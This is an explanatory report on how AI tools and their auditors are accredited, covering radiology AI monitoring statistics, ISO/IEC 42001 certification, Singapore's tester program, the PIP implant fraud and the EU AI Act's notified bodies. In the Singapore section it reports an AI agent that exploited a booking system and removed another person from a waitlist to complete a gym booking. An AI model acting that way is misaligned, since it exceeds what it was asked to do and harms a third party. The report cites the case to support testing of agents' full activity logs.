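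An accreditor could ask for a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's results to re-read a random sample of scans, including ones on which the tool and the report agreed. This is laborious, and even a large sample can leave doubt. If the radiologist re-read 300 scans that the tool and the report had both called clear and found no bleeds, up to about 1 percent of such scans could still contain one. Where 5 percent of scans have a known bleed, a 1 percent miss rate would mean almost one missed bleed for every five known ones.

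### When an alarm would sound

Concordance is more useful for detecting change. If a tool normally agrees with 94 percent of reports and the rate suddenly falls, something has probably changed in the tool, the scanners, the patients or the reports. The facility needs to know how large a fall chance alone could explain.

A common rule is to trigger an alert when the rate falls more than three standard deviations below normal. With a normal rate of 94 percent and 500 exams a month, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 500, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the alert triggers below about 91 percent. For a subgroup of 20 exams, such as a hospital's head scans of children, the standard deviation is 5.3 points and the alert triggers only below about 78 percent.

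The table shows what happens if the tool gets much worse and its rate of disagreement doubles, from 6 to 12 percent.

| Exams a month | Alarm sounds below | Disagreements needed for an alarm | Normal number of disagreements | Chance of an alarm each month after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91% | 46 | 30 | About 98% |
| 100 | 87% | 14 | 6 | About 30% |
| 20 | 78% | 5 | About 1 | About 8% |

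The large site would almost certainly notice the problem within a month, but in the subgroup of 20 it would typically last most of a year before triggering the alarm. A big hospital can miss a problem just as a small one can, because its overall rate may look normal while the tool fails on the few children the hospital scans.

Small sites therefore need to pool their data. Twenty-five sites with 20 exams each have 500 in total, enough to reveal a bad software update that reached all of them. As with pooled acceptance tests, the average can hide a fault at a single hospital, but a hospital that small has only one or two disagreements in a normal month, so a radiologist can review each one.

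Facilities can also use a chart that adds up small departures from normal over time, so a modest but steady decline eventually crosses a limit. Luis and colleagues used such charts to follow how often two chest X-ray tools reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The rates for most findings stayed stable, but four triggered a signal. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many charts at once.

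The researchers also lost raw data at one of the two sites because the monitoring software kept it for only 30 days and they didn't extract it in time. An accreditor that visits every few years would find almost nothing to inspect in such a system, so it would need to tell facilities how long to keep their records.

### Two laws that made imaging accreditation compulsory

No law requires American facilities to take part in the College's AI program. According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, nobody requires them to monitor radiology AI continuously, and the College hopes Assess-AI will eventually influence legislation. Congress has twice made accreditation compulsory for other parts of imaging.

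The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 is the stricter of the two laws. Since October 1994, a facility has needed an FDA certificate to perform mammograms lawfully, and it can't get a full certificate without accreditation. The College's voluntary program thus became one of the main ways to meet a legal requirement. Government inspectors also visit facilities, normally every year.

Under this law, accreditors score actual patients' mammograms on eight attributes, including breast positioning, sharpness and contrast. Each facility chooses the images for its regular review, so it can send its best work, but accreditors must also conduct random image reviews at a small share of facilities each year. If a facility's images are bad enough to put patients at serious risk, the FDA can require the facility to notify those patients.

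Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in 1998 that X-ray quality had improved under the Act and that women's access to mammograms had not suffered. They could not tell whether women's health had improved. The Act applied almost everywhere at once, which left no good comparison group, and better equipment may have contributed to the improvement in X-ray quality.

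The Institute of Medicine found in *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) that the technical quality of mammograms had improved but radiologists' interpretations still varied a good deal. Accreditors had checked the quality of the images but not whether radiologists found the cancers in them. An accreditation program for AI that mostly checks policies could similarly improve those policies without reducing the number of missed bleeds.

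Under the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008, Medicare pays suppliers outside hospitals for performing CT, MRI and nuclear medicine scans only if they are accredited by an approved organization. This requirement took effect in January 2012.

There is less evidence that this law worked. In 2013 the same auditors, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, called on CMS to set minimum national standards and oversee the accreditors better. A year later they reported that they couldn't separate the law's effect on patients' access to scans from that of other policy changes. Neither report showed that patients got more accurate diagnoses.

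The 2008 law might still be the quicker way to make AI accreditation compulsory, because it lets the federal health department add to the standards that accreditors apply. If the College alone added AI testing to its CT accreditation, an outpatient center could switch to another approved accreditor, but a federal standard would apply to every accreditor. However, the law covers performing a scan, not interpreting it, and most of these AI tools assist with interpretation. It also excludes hospitals. Most of the head scans in Flanders's study came from emergency departments, so the law would probably not cover most uses of brain-bleed tools.

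A law modeled on the mammography act could cover hospitals too, but Congress would have to pass it, and accreditors would need an AI equivalent of the image review. They could pick scans at random from a facility's archive, have outside radiologists read them, and compare those readings with the AI tool's results. If 5 percent of scans show a brain bleed, the radiologists would have to read about 2,000 scans per facility to find 100 bleeds. A mammography reviewer needs only a handful of images because a single image can show that a breast was badly positioned, but measuring how often a tool misses bleeds requires scans from many patients.

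## ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's tester program: accrediting those who check AI

Hospital accreditors and the American College of Radiology deal only with health care. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, applies to any organization that builds or uses AI, so a bank, a hospital and the company that sells software to both can all be certified to it. A certifier audits the organization, and a national accreditation body checks the certifier.

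An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier reads a company's records and questions its staff, but doesn't normally run its AI. In October 2026, a foundation in Singapore accredited its first group of firms that test AI systems by running them.

### How a company gets and keeps the certificate

Suppose a company sells software to hospitals and has 100 AI systems, including an emergency triage tool. A large customer has asked it for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

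The company first chooses the scope, meaning the products, offices and activities that its management system will cover. It could include all 100 of its AI systems or only ten. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced a certificate that covered four of its many services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe.

The company then does a risk assessment of what could go wrong and how likely it is, and an impact assessment of what each system could do to people. For example, the triage tool could make a patient with a heart attack wait. The company uses both assessments to choose its controls, the specific safeguards it will operate. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing, monitoring and suppliers. The company can leave one out if it gives a reason, and it records these choices in a statement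 of applicability.

Before the certifier arrives, the company must also audit itself and have senior managers review how the management system is working.

The certifier's own audit has two stages. In the first, auditors review the documents and decide whether the company is ready. In the second, they visit, interview staff and look for evidence that the controls operate in practice. For the triage tool, they might ask for the impact assessment, the test report and the log of complaints from hospitals. If they find a serious failure, the company has to correct it before it can get the certificate. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

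The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, then carry out a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. This means the auditors found no breach of the standard in what they examined, but the four services could still give customers wrong answers.

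The accreditation body inspects the certifier's files and sends assessors to watch some of its audits. An assessor might notice that an auditor accepted a test report without reading it, but she wouldn't test the triage tool herself because her job is to judge the auditor.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

Certifiers originally audited AI management systems under general rules that also cover systems such as a factory's environmental policies. In July 2025, ISO supplemented these rules with ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). AWS had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate eight months earlier.

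Under the new rules, every auditor needs a university-level education, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and must have recently completed either ten days of auditing or three management-system audits.

One year is not much, since an auditor could spend it writing AI policies and never measure how often a model is wrong. The audit team as a whole needs broader expertise, including machine learning, data quality and bias. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed.

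Lead auditors are supposed to learn under someone who has already conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so by 2025, which is presumably why three information-security audits can count instead until the end of 2027. Some lead auditors will therefore have learned mostly through information-security audits.

ISO/IEC 42006 also contains binding rules for calculating audit length, followed by worked examples. These rules make it harder for certifiers to compete by rushing, as McAllister's factory auditors did.

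The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than Medicare's, which limit when accreditors may sell advice but don't ban it. A certifier may never advise an ISO/IEC 42001 client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do the client's internal audit, even under another name, or outsource its own audit work.

The most useful rule for getting evidence requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the company grants access.

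An auditor can therefore refuse to certify the company that makes the triage tool until she sees its test data. A hospital accreditor usually can't do this because it has no agreement with the developer. But the company could look for a less demanding certifier, and the first would lose the fee.

### What a certificate covers

Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the "use of Artificial Intelligence to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products," as well as the use of AI in consulting and internal processes. This wording mostly describes how Auditdata's staff use AI in their own work. A customer who wants to know whether the auditors considered an AI feature in a particular product would have to ask, and should probably also request the statement of applicability.

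The certificate also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services." ISO/IEC 42006 requires every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to include this information. The maker of the triage tool can advertise its certified management system, but it can't put an ISO/IEC 42001 label on the tool.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum accuracy for any model. A company seeking certification writes its own criteria, and the auditor checks that it has them and follows them. If the company decides that its triage tool must catch 60 percent of critically ill patients, and its records show that the tool catches 62 percent, it has met its criterion, even though a hospital might consider that rate too low.

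An auditor who asked Epic for proof that it had tested its sepsis model could have accepted the company's own figures. The standard wouldn't have required her to ask how Epic dated the start of sepsis, though a very good auditor might have asked and learned why those figures could mislead a hospital.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that this is a general weakness of AI governance. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns outcomes that outsiders can verify. They also warn that if buyers can't tell a careful developer from one that merely claims to be careful, buyers discount both developers' claims, and the careful one gets little return on its spending. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and proposes a new, outcome-based certification, so the researchers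 have an interest in finding existing certification inadequate.

They are right that a good process doesn't guarantee a good result. But outcomes are hard to certify, because a hospital's death rate depends on much more than its software. A management system can also help without proving anything about accuracy, because a company that must review complaints every month is more likely to notice that hospitals keep reporting missed patients.

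### The odds of missing an untested system

Auditors rarely have time to examine everything in scope, so they take a sample. Suppose a company never tested five of its 100 AI systems, and the auditor picks ten systems at random and asks for their test reports.

The chance that the first system she picks has been tested is 95 in 100. If it has, the chance for the second is 94 in 99, then 93 in 98 for the third, and so on. Multiplying all ten fractions gives about a 58 percent chance that she sees ten test reports, finds nothing wrong and never learns about the five untested systems.

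| AI systems sampled | Chance of missing all five untested systems |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 30 | 16% |
| 45 | 5% |

She would have to examine 45 of the 100 systems to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one system were untested, a sample of ten would miss it nine times out of ten.

Surveillance visits make auditors more likely to find an untested system. If they look at ten systems in the first audit and ten different ones at each of two yearly visits, the chance that they miss all five untested systems falls to 16 percent. But by then, hospitals may have used those systems for two years.

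An auditor can do better than a random sample by starting with the most dangerous systems. She would probably ask about the triage tool before the meeting scheduler. But she may rely on the company's own risk ratings to decide which systems are dangerous, and a company that has never tested a system may also have underrated its risk.

The calculation also assumes that the list of 100 systems is complete. If staff use another 20 that nobody recorded, the auditor can't pick them, however large her sample.

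### What Canada's trial found

In Canada's trial of AI accreditation, EY assessed ATB Financial's AI processes. The biggest difficulty was checking whether the bank's list of AI models was complete. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) says that neither ATB nor EY could easily tell. Some models might be in departments that don't normally build them, inside a supplier's product, or in ordinary business software that had gained an AI feature.

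A bank is fairly well placed to try this, because financial regulators already expect banks to keep track of their models, and ATB had a team for it. A typical retailer or hospital would presumably find it harder.

The trial tried to measure whether the draft standard helped. ATB filled in the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores an algorithm on its risks and on what the organization does about them. EY turned the draft standard into specific controls and compared ATB's practices with them. ATB then repeated the assessment, and its score for mitigating risk went up.

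The trial is weak evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer, because it covered only one company and had no comparison group. The score also counts safeguards, so adding them should raise it whether or not the company's algorithms make fewer mistakes.

EY also worked out controls that would guide ATB toward compliance, while the Council noted that a certifier would ordinarily only assess. ISO/IEC 42006 now forbids certifiers from giving such company-specific advice, so a company in ATB's position would have to work alone or hire a separate consultant.

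Some difficulties came from the draft's wording. Participants disagreed about what "organization" and "bias" covered. They reported this to the international committee, which couldn't incorporate their feedback into the standard. ATB also couldn't always tell whether it needed every item of evidence on the list or could choose among them. If two certifiers interpret this differently, the same company could pass with one and fail with the other.

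ATB also found it hard to make sure that its suppliers developed AI responsibly, because a supplier has to agree to the contract and may not want the standard's controls in it.

EY was also unsure how to treat a company that manages its older AI models well but has only begun to manage generative AI. A certificate is either valid or not, so customers can't see that difference from it unless its scope excludes generative AI.

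The Council also arranged a separate assessment of one AI system, which makes recommendations to ATB's customers. The Responsible AI Institute, which had written the criteria, did this with a testing partner, Fairly AI. It started with about 100 questions and removed or changed around five. Some requirements didn't apply because the system counted as low-risk, so the trial doesn't show much about how the criteria would work for something like the triage tool. The Council concluded that assessors should look at both the organization and its AI systems, much as they do with medical devices.

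### Accredited certifiers and the "wild west"

The best-known certifier is probably BSI, the British Standards Institution. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025), a BSI press release, announced that the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2026, BSI added accreditation from the American body, ANAB, and said it was the first certifier to hold all three (BSI, 2026). Others have followed, including the American firm Aprio in July, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

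In a 2025 announcement, BSI warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers as firms rush to sell AI audits. BSI sells accredited audits, so it has an interest in saying this, but the concern is fair. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's technology department, DSIT, counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Most of these companies aren't independent third parties, let alone accredited certifiers. A customer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a website has to look up who issued the certificate and who, if anyone, checks the issuer.

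But an accredited certifier can oversell too. According to BSI, a company that works with an accredited certifier can show that it builds and runs its AI "ethically, transparently, and with robust governance." An auditor can learn a fair amount about governance from minutes and interviews, but a certificate for a management system can't by itself support the much bigger claim that an AI system is ethical.

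Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are probably still rare compared with those for older standards. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, an October 2026 announcement from the umbrella group of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards surveyed. The survey included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time.

| Standard | Subject | Valid certificates, end of 2025 |
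|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,611,729 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 739,390 |
| ISO 45001 | Safety at work | 599,532 |
| All others in the survey, including ISO/IEC 42001 | Various | About 330,000 |

The last figure is the total minus the first three rows. It combines ISO/IEC 42001 with well-established standards such as the one for information security, so it is only an upper limit for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's own research found that 26 percent of organizations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Aligning with a standard is much easier than passing an audit, because a company can judge its own alignment. The survey also leaves out certificates from unaccredited certifiers, the ones BSI is worried about.

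### Immature standards and industry's influence

The most common objections to AI standards concern the standards themselves, not only how certifiers apply them. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, drew three criticisms from public comments on AI accountability: AI standards were immature, they mostly avoided saying how much risk is acceptable, and industry dominated the process of writing them.

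The first criticism is weaker now than when NTIA published its review in March 2024. At that time, ISO/IEC 42001 was only a few months old and ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. But standards bodies remain slow. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and ISO/IEC 42001 took about four.

The second criticism still applies. A standard can describe how to measure whether a model is less accurate for some groups of patients without setting a limit on the gap. NTIA warned that the public therefore can't assume that a company that complies has dealt with its risks acceptably.

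NTIA said that standards committees may not be equipped to settle questions such as how much unfairness to tolerate. That is a political matter, and a committee of engineers and company representatives has no mandate to decide it for everyone else. A standard without fixed limits is also less likely to become outdated. NTIA concluded that legislatures and regulators need to set the limits and make companies comply with them.

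This division of labor is reasonable, but it works only if the legislature sets the limit. Otherwise, the company sets the limit for its own triage tool, and a certificate may give that limit more authority than it deserves.

Industry's influence is the hardest of the three problems to measure. Companies can afford to send people to years of committee meetings, while patient groups often can't. BSI also represents Britain in ISO's work while selling certification against ISO's standards. An organization that earns money from audits has little reason to argue that audits are the wrong tool, though this doesn't show that BSI shapes the standards to suit its business.

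NTIA's remedy is to bring in more people from outside industry and make the documents easier to get. It found at least one draft AI standard that outsiders couldn't read without joining the process, and calculated that buying the published standards its commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, so a patient group that wanted to object to what an auditor must check would first have to pay to read it.

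NTIA also mentioned a different approach used by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that has tested commercial facial recognition software since 2002 and published the results. The tests revealed differences in accuracy by race and gender that an audit of the developers' policies might never have found.

### Singapore accredits firms that run tests

Singapore has both kinds of accreditation. The Singapore Accreditation Council, the national accreditation body, opened a program for ISO/IEC 42001 on 17 February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs a separate program for firms that test AI systems for other companies. The Foundation announced the program in May 2026 and named the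 first accredited firms on 14 October.

The tester program followed an experiment from March to May 2025 in which companies that had deployed generative AI worked with specialist firms to test it, according to the AI Verify Foundation. More than 30 organizations took part. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) announced the results that May, along with a "starter kit" to help others test such applications. The Foundation and IMDA then set up the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a continuing program that matches companies with testers.

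IMDA's newest starter kit, which draws on the sandbox, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), testers should identify the risks, design tests, analyze the results and activity logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. They should check what the agent does throughout a task as well as its final output.

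*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes how someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got into the class could have recorded a success and missed the removal, which the activity log would have shown.

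To enter the accreditation program, a firm must sell a testing service for generative AI applications, such as chatbots, and not just a software product that runs tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists what the assessors examine:

- whether the firm can do the specific kinds of testing it claims, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit
- its track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore
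- its finances
- its staff and capacity to take on work
- whether the business it says it does matches what it can actually do

Only the first item directly concerns a tester's ability to find faults. The financial check is still sensible, because a bankrupt firm can't retest a tool after an update. A commitment to Singapore probably matters more to the country's economy than to the quality of the tests.

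The Foundation accredited five firms in the first group: PwC Singapore, Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering. Each is accredited for particular kinds of testing, and IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that accreditation doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system. This limit is important now that companies are adopting agents, because a firm that is good at finding harmful answers from a chatbot may have no experience testing an agent that can change another company's records.

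| | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Accredited tester in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the firm | A national accreditation body | AI Verify Foundation |
| What the firm examines | A company's management system | An AI application |
| Main evidence | Documents, records and interviews | The application's behavior in tests |
| What the client gets | A three-year certificate, with yearly visits | Findings about the application at the time of the test |
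| What the client can't claim | That a product has an ISO/IEC 42001 label | That the application is free of risk |

The Foundation says a test's findings apply only at the time of the test and only to the risks that the tester and its client agreed on. They do not cover later updates, new kinds of risk, differences between the test environment and the one where people use the application, or problems that arise when it connects to other companies' software. The organization that buys the application is still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

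A hospital in Singapore could therefore receive a good report on a triage chatbot and still need to test it on its own patients. If the developer then updated the chatbot, the hospital would also need to know whether anyone had repeated the tests.

Firms pay no application or accreditation fee, so the Foundation doesn't depend on them for income the way hospital accreditors depend on hospitals. But it still has reasons to be lenient. It wants to build up a testing industry, and it may introduce accredited firms to possible customers. Its parent consulted more than 20 companies that use or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on the starter kit for agents. Those companies know the technology well, but they would also benefit from tests their products can pass.

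A more direct problem is that the company that built or bought the application usually hires the tester, helps choose which risks to test and decides how much to spend. Accreditation can show that a testing firm is able to do a thorough test, but the client may have paid for a quick one. The program also doesn't require companies to hire a tester, so a developer that suspects its product is faulty can choose not to apply.

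Accreditation lasts only 12 months, which suits a field that changes this quickly. The Foundation could use each renewal to measure how well firms test, much as proficiency testing does for medical laboratories. It could give every firm the same application with 20 hidden faults and count how many each one finds. A hospital choosing between a firm that found 18 and one that found 9 would learn more from those counts than from either firm's finances.

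## European notified bodies: the PIP breast implants and the AI Act

In the European Union, a manufacturer can't legally sell a breast implant or a pacemaker until a notified body has assessed it. A notified body is an organization, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to do these assessments. Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies will also assess some AI systems, and they will be able to demand more evidence than the Joint Commission, URAC or an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can.

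Legal powers like these don't guarantee that an assessor uses them. For more than a decade, a notified body certified a company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

### How PIP deceived its auditors

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was one of the world's largest makers of breast implants. It had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, NuSil, but it filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone.

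PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system, which meant checking that PIP had sound procedures for making implants and followed them. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, and told PIP in advance every time. They never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

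Before the visits, employees hid the industrial silicone and its paperwork. The production records the auditors saw listed the approved gel. PIP had written these records to agree with one another, so an auditor could have studied them at length without finding a contradiction.

Records that PIP didn't control, such as its supplier's invoices, would have been harder to fake. A factory that puts 300 grams of gel into each of 100,000 implants a year needs 30 tonnes. If the invoices show only 10 tonnes of approved gel, the other 20 must have come from somewhere else. A laboratory test would have been quicker. If three in four implants contained the wrong gel, an auditor who picked three at random from the warehouse would have had a 1 in 64 chance of getting three with the right gel.

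The fraud was discovered because surgeons noticed that PIP implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010, inspectors from the French agency for health products went to the factory and found containers of industrial silicone. The agency stopped sales within weeks, and PIP soon became insolvent. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women in more than 60 countries had PIP implants. A British expert review concluded in 2012 that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel caused cancer. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

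### When a notified body has to look harder

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French discovery, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. She couldn't recover money from the insolvent manufacturer, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, published before the ruling, she argued that TÜV Rheinland could have detected the fraud by reviewing PIP's business records, visiting without notice and testing the products.

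Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law on medical devices had required of notified bodies. On 16 February 2017, in case C-219/15, the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the law, it had to take the steps needed to find out and act.

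There is a good legal argument for this ruling. The directive then in force said that notified bodies "may" pay unannounced visits and test products, and to rule otherwise the court would have had to turn that permission into a duty for every device. The ruling is much harder to defend as a way to catch fraud. PIP's purchases of approved gel would have been evidence against it, but TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to look at them until it had other evidence. A manufacturer could therefore expect an easier inspection if it hid its fraud well.

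The court also ruled that notified bodies exist to protect the people who receive the devices. It left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages from a negligent notified body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

French and German courts handled the case differently. The Commercial Court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The French litigation depended partly on the fact that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

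In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nobody had shown that TÜV Rheinland had grounds for suspicion at the time. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients. Two women with the same implants, approved by the same certifier, could therefore get different results in France and Germany.

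Liability gives a certifier a financial reason to be suspicious of a customer that pays its fees. It also gives injured people someone to sue when the manufacturer has no money left. But it works slowly. The Paris ruling came 11 years after the inspectors' visit. A certifier that expects to pay for its customers' frauds might also raise its prices or stop assessing risky products, which could leave honest manufacturers with nobody to certify them.

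Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, consider what the Schmitt ruling means for medical devices and for private certification in EU law. The ruling is likely to matter for AI too. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state covers them, but it doesn't give someone harmed by a certified AI system a right to sue the notified body. That person would have to rely on national law, as Schmitt did.

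### What the EU changed in 2017

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation turned several powers that TÜV Rheinland hadn't used into duties. Notified bodies must still audit manufacturers at least once a year. They must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and test samples from the production line, finished stock or the market. The same person generally may not lead a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row.

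For the riskiest devices, the notified body must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities of these materials a manufacturer bought or made match the number of devices it finished. Invoices like PIP's are relevant to that second check.

These rules would have made PIP's fraud much harder to sustain, though one surprise visit in five years still leaves a manufacturer a lot of time to cheat. It could also keep a second store of gel in another building. The requirement to test samples probably helps more than the surprise visits, because employees can hide a drum of gel in an hour but can't replace the gel in thousands of finished implants.

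Stricter rules also made notified bodies scarcer. They had to apply for new designations, and only about 20 held one when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. Manufacturers struggled to get appointments, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. A similar shortage could delay AI systems if many developers need a notified body at once.

### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

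The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who gets a loan. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, is also high-risk if the law on that product requires outside assessment. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, among other things.

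The Act puts most of these duties on the "provider." The provider is usually the developer, but it can also be a company that has someone else build the system and sells it under its own name, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

A provider can show that it meets the requirements by assessing itself, which is called internal control, or by having a notified body assess it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out which providers may use each route, and the EU amended the part on regulated products in July 2026.

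| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, or courts and elections | The provider |
| Biometric AI, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied the official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric AI, if those standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
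| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

When a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs outside assessment, a public authority acts as the notified body, so the developer can't choose a lenient assessor.

Under internal control, a company can sell a bank software that scores loan applicants without having anyone outside the company test it first. The company checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also confirms that it designed the software, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that European products carry, and registers the software in an EU database.

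This requires more than the attestation behind the College of Radiology's ARCH-AI badge, because the company must keep a detailed file that an authority can later demand.

The EU chose self-assessment for most Annex III systems partly because certifiers had little experience with them. Another reason, given in the Act's preamble, is the different nature of the risks. A notified body that knows how to test a pacemaker may not know how to judge whether loan software treats applicants fairly. The Commission can move more systems to outside assessment without a new law, but it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

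The argument about experience is reasonable for the first few years but becomes circular after that, because certifiers won't learn to assess loan software if no law or customer requires it. The argument also doesn't explain why the police should be able to buy crime-analysis software that only its developer has assessed, when face recognition for the same force may need an outside check.

A triage tool for an emergency department could fall under two sets of rules. Annex III covers emergency patient triage, which on its own would require internal control. But software that helps clinicians decide on treatment is usually also a medical device, and most such software needs a notified body. When both sets of rules apply, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI, requires the provider to follow the procedure for medical devices.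 A developer could still try to avoid a notified body by describing its tool as administrative software that only sorts a queue.

### What a notified body may demand

Annex VII to the AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, sets out how a notified body assesses an AI system. It has the fullest legal list of evidence of any of the regimes examined so far. The annex applies in full to biometric systems that go through a notified body, and its main powers over evidence also apply to AI in regulated products.

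The provider of a biometric system first submits a description of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems it covers, and the technical documentation for each one. The documentation must include the testing methods and data, the measures of accuracy, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies have to tell one another when they refuse an approval, so a provider can't easily hide a refusal when it applies to another one.

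A notified body can then go beyond the file. The table applies its powers to the triage tool.

| Evidence | When the notified body can get it | What it could learn about the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Always | How the developer says it tested the tool |
| Training, validation and test data | Where relevant and necessary for its task | Which patients the developer included |
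| More evidence or more tests by the developer | When it needs them for a proper assessment | Whether the tool also works on older patients, for example |
| Tests by the notified body itself | When the developer's tests don't satisfy it | Whether the developer's figures are right |
| The trained model and its parameters | As a last resort, on a reasoned request | Whether the model is the one the developer described |

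Hospital accreditation has no equivalent of the fourth row. A notified body that doubts a vendor's accuracy figures must run adequate tests itself, "as appropriate," whereas a Joint Commission reviewer with the same doubts can tell the hospital to ask more questions.

An assessor with access to the test data for Epic's sepsis model could have recalculated its accuracy, leaving out scores generated after doctors had ordered antibiotics. But she would have had to think of this herself, because Annex VII gives assessors access to the data and doesn't specify which calculations to do.

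Access to the model is much harder to get. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable ways of checking and find them insufficient, and it must respect trade secrets. A developer's lawyers could argue at length about whether one more test would be enough. For most questions about accuracy the restriction may not matter, because an assessor can learn how often a tool misses sick patients by running it, without seeing its parameters.

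If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again. Retraining a large model could cost far more than rewriting a policy, so the rule gives the developer a strong reason to get the data right, and perhaps also to hide any faults in them.

A biometric system that passes gets a certificate. The developer must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. If the system continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer described in its original file don't trigger a new assessment.

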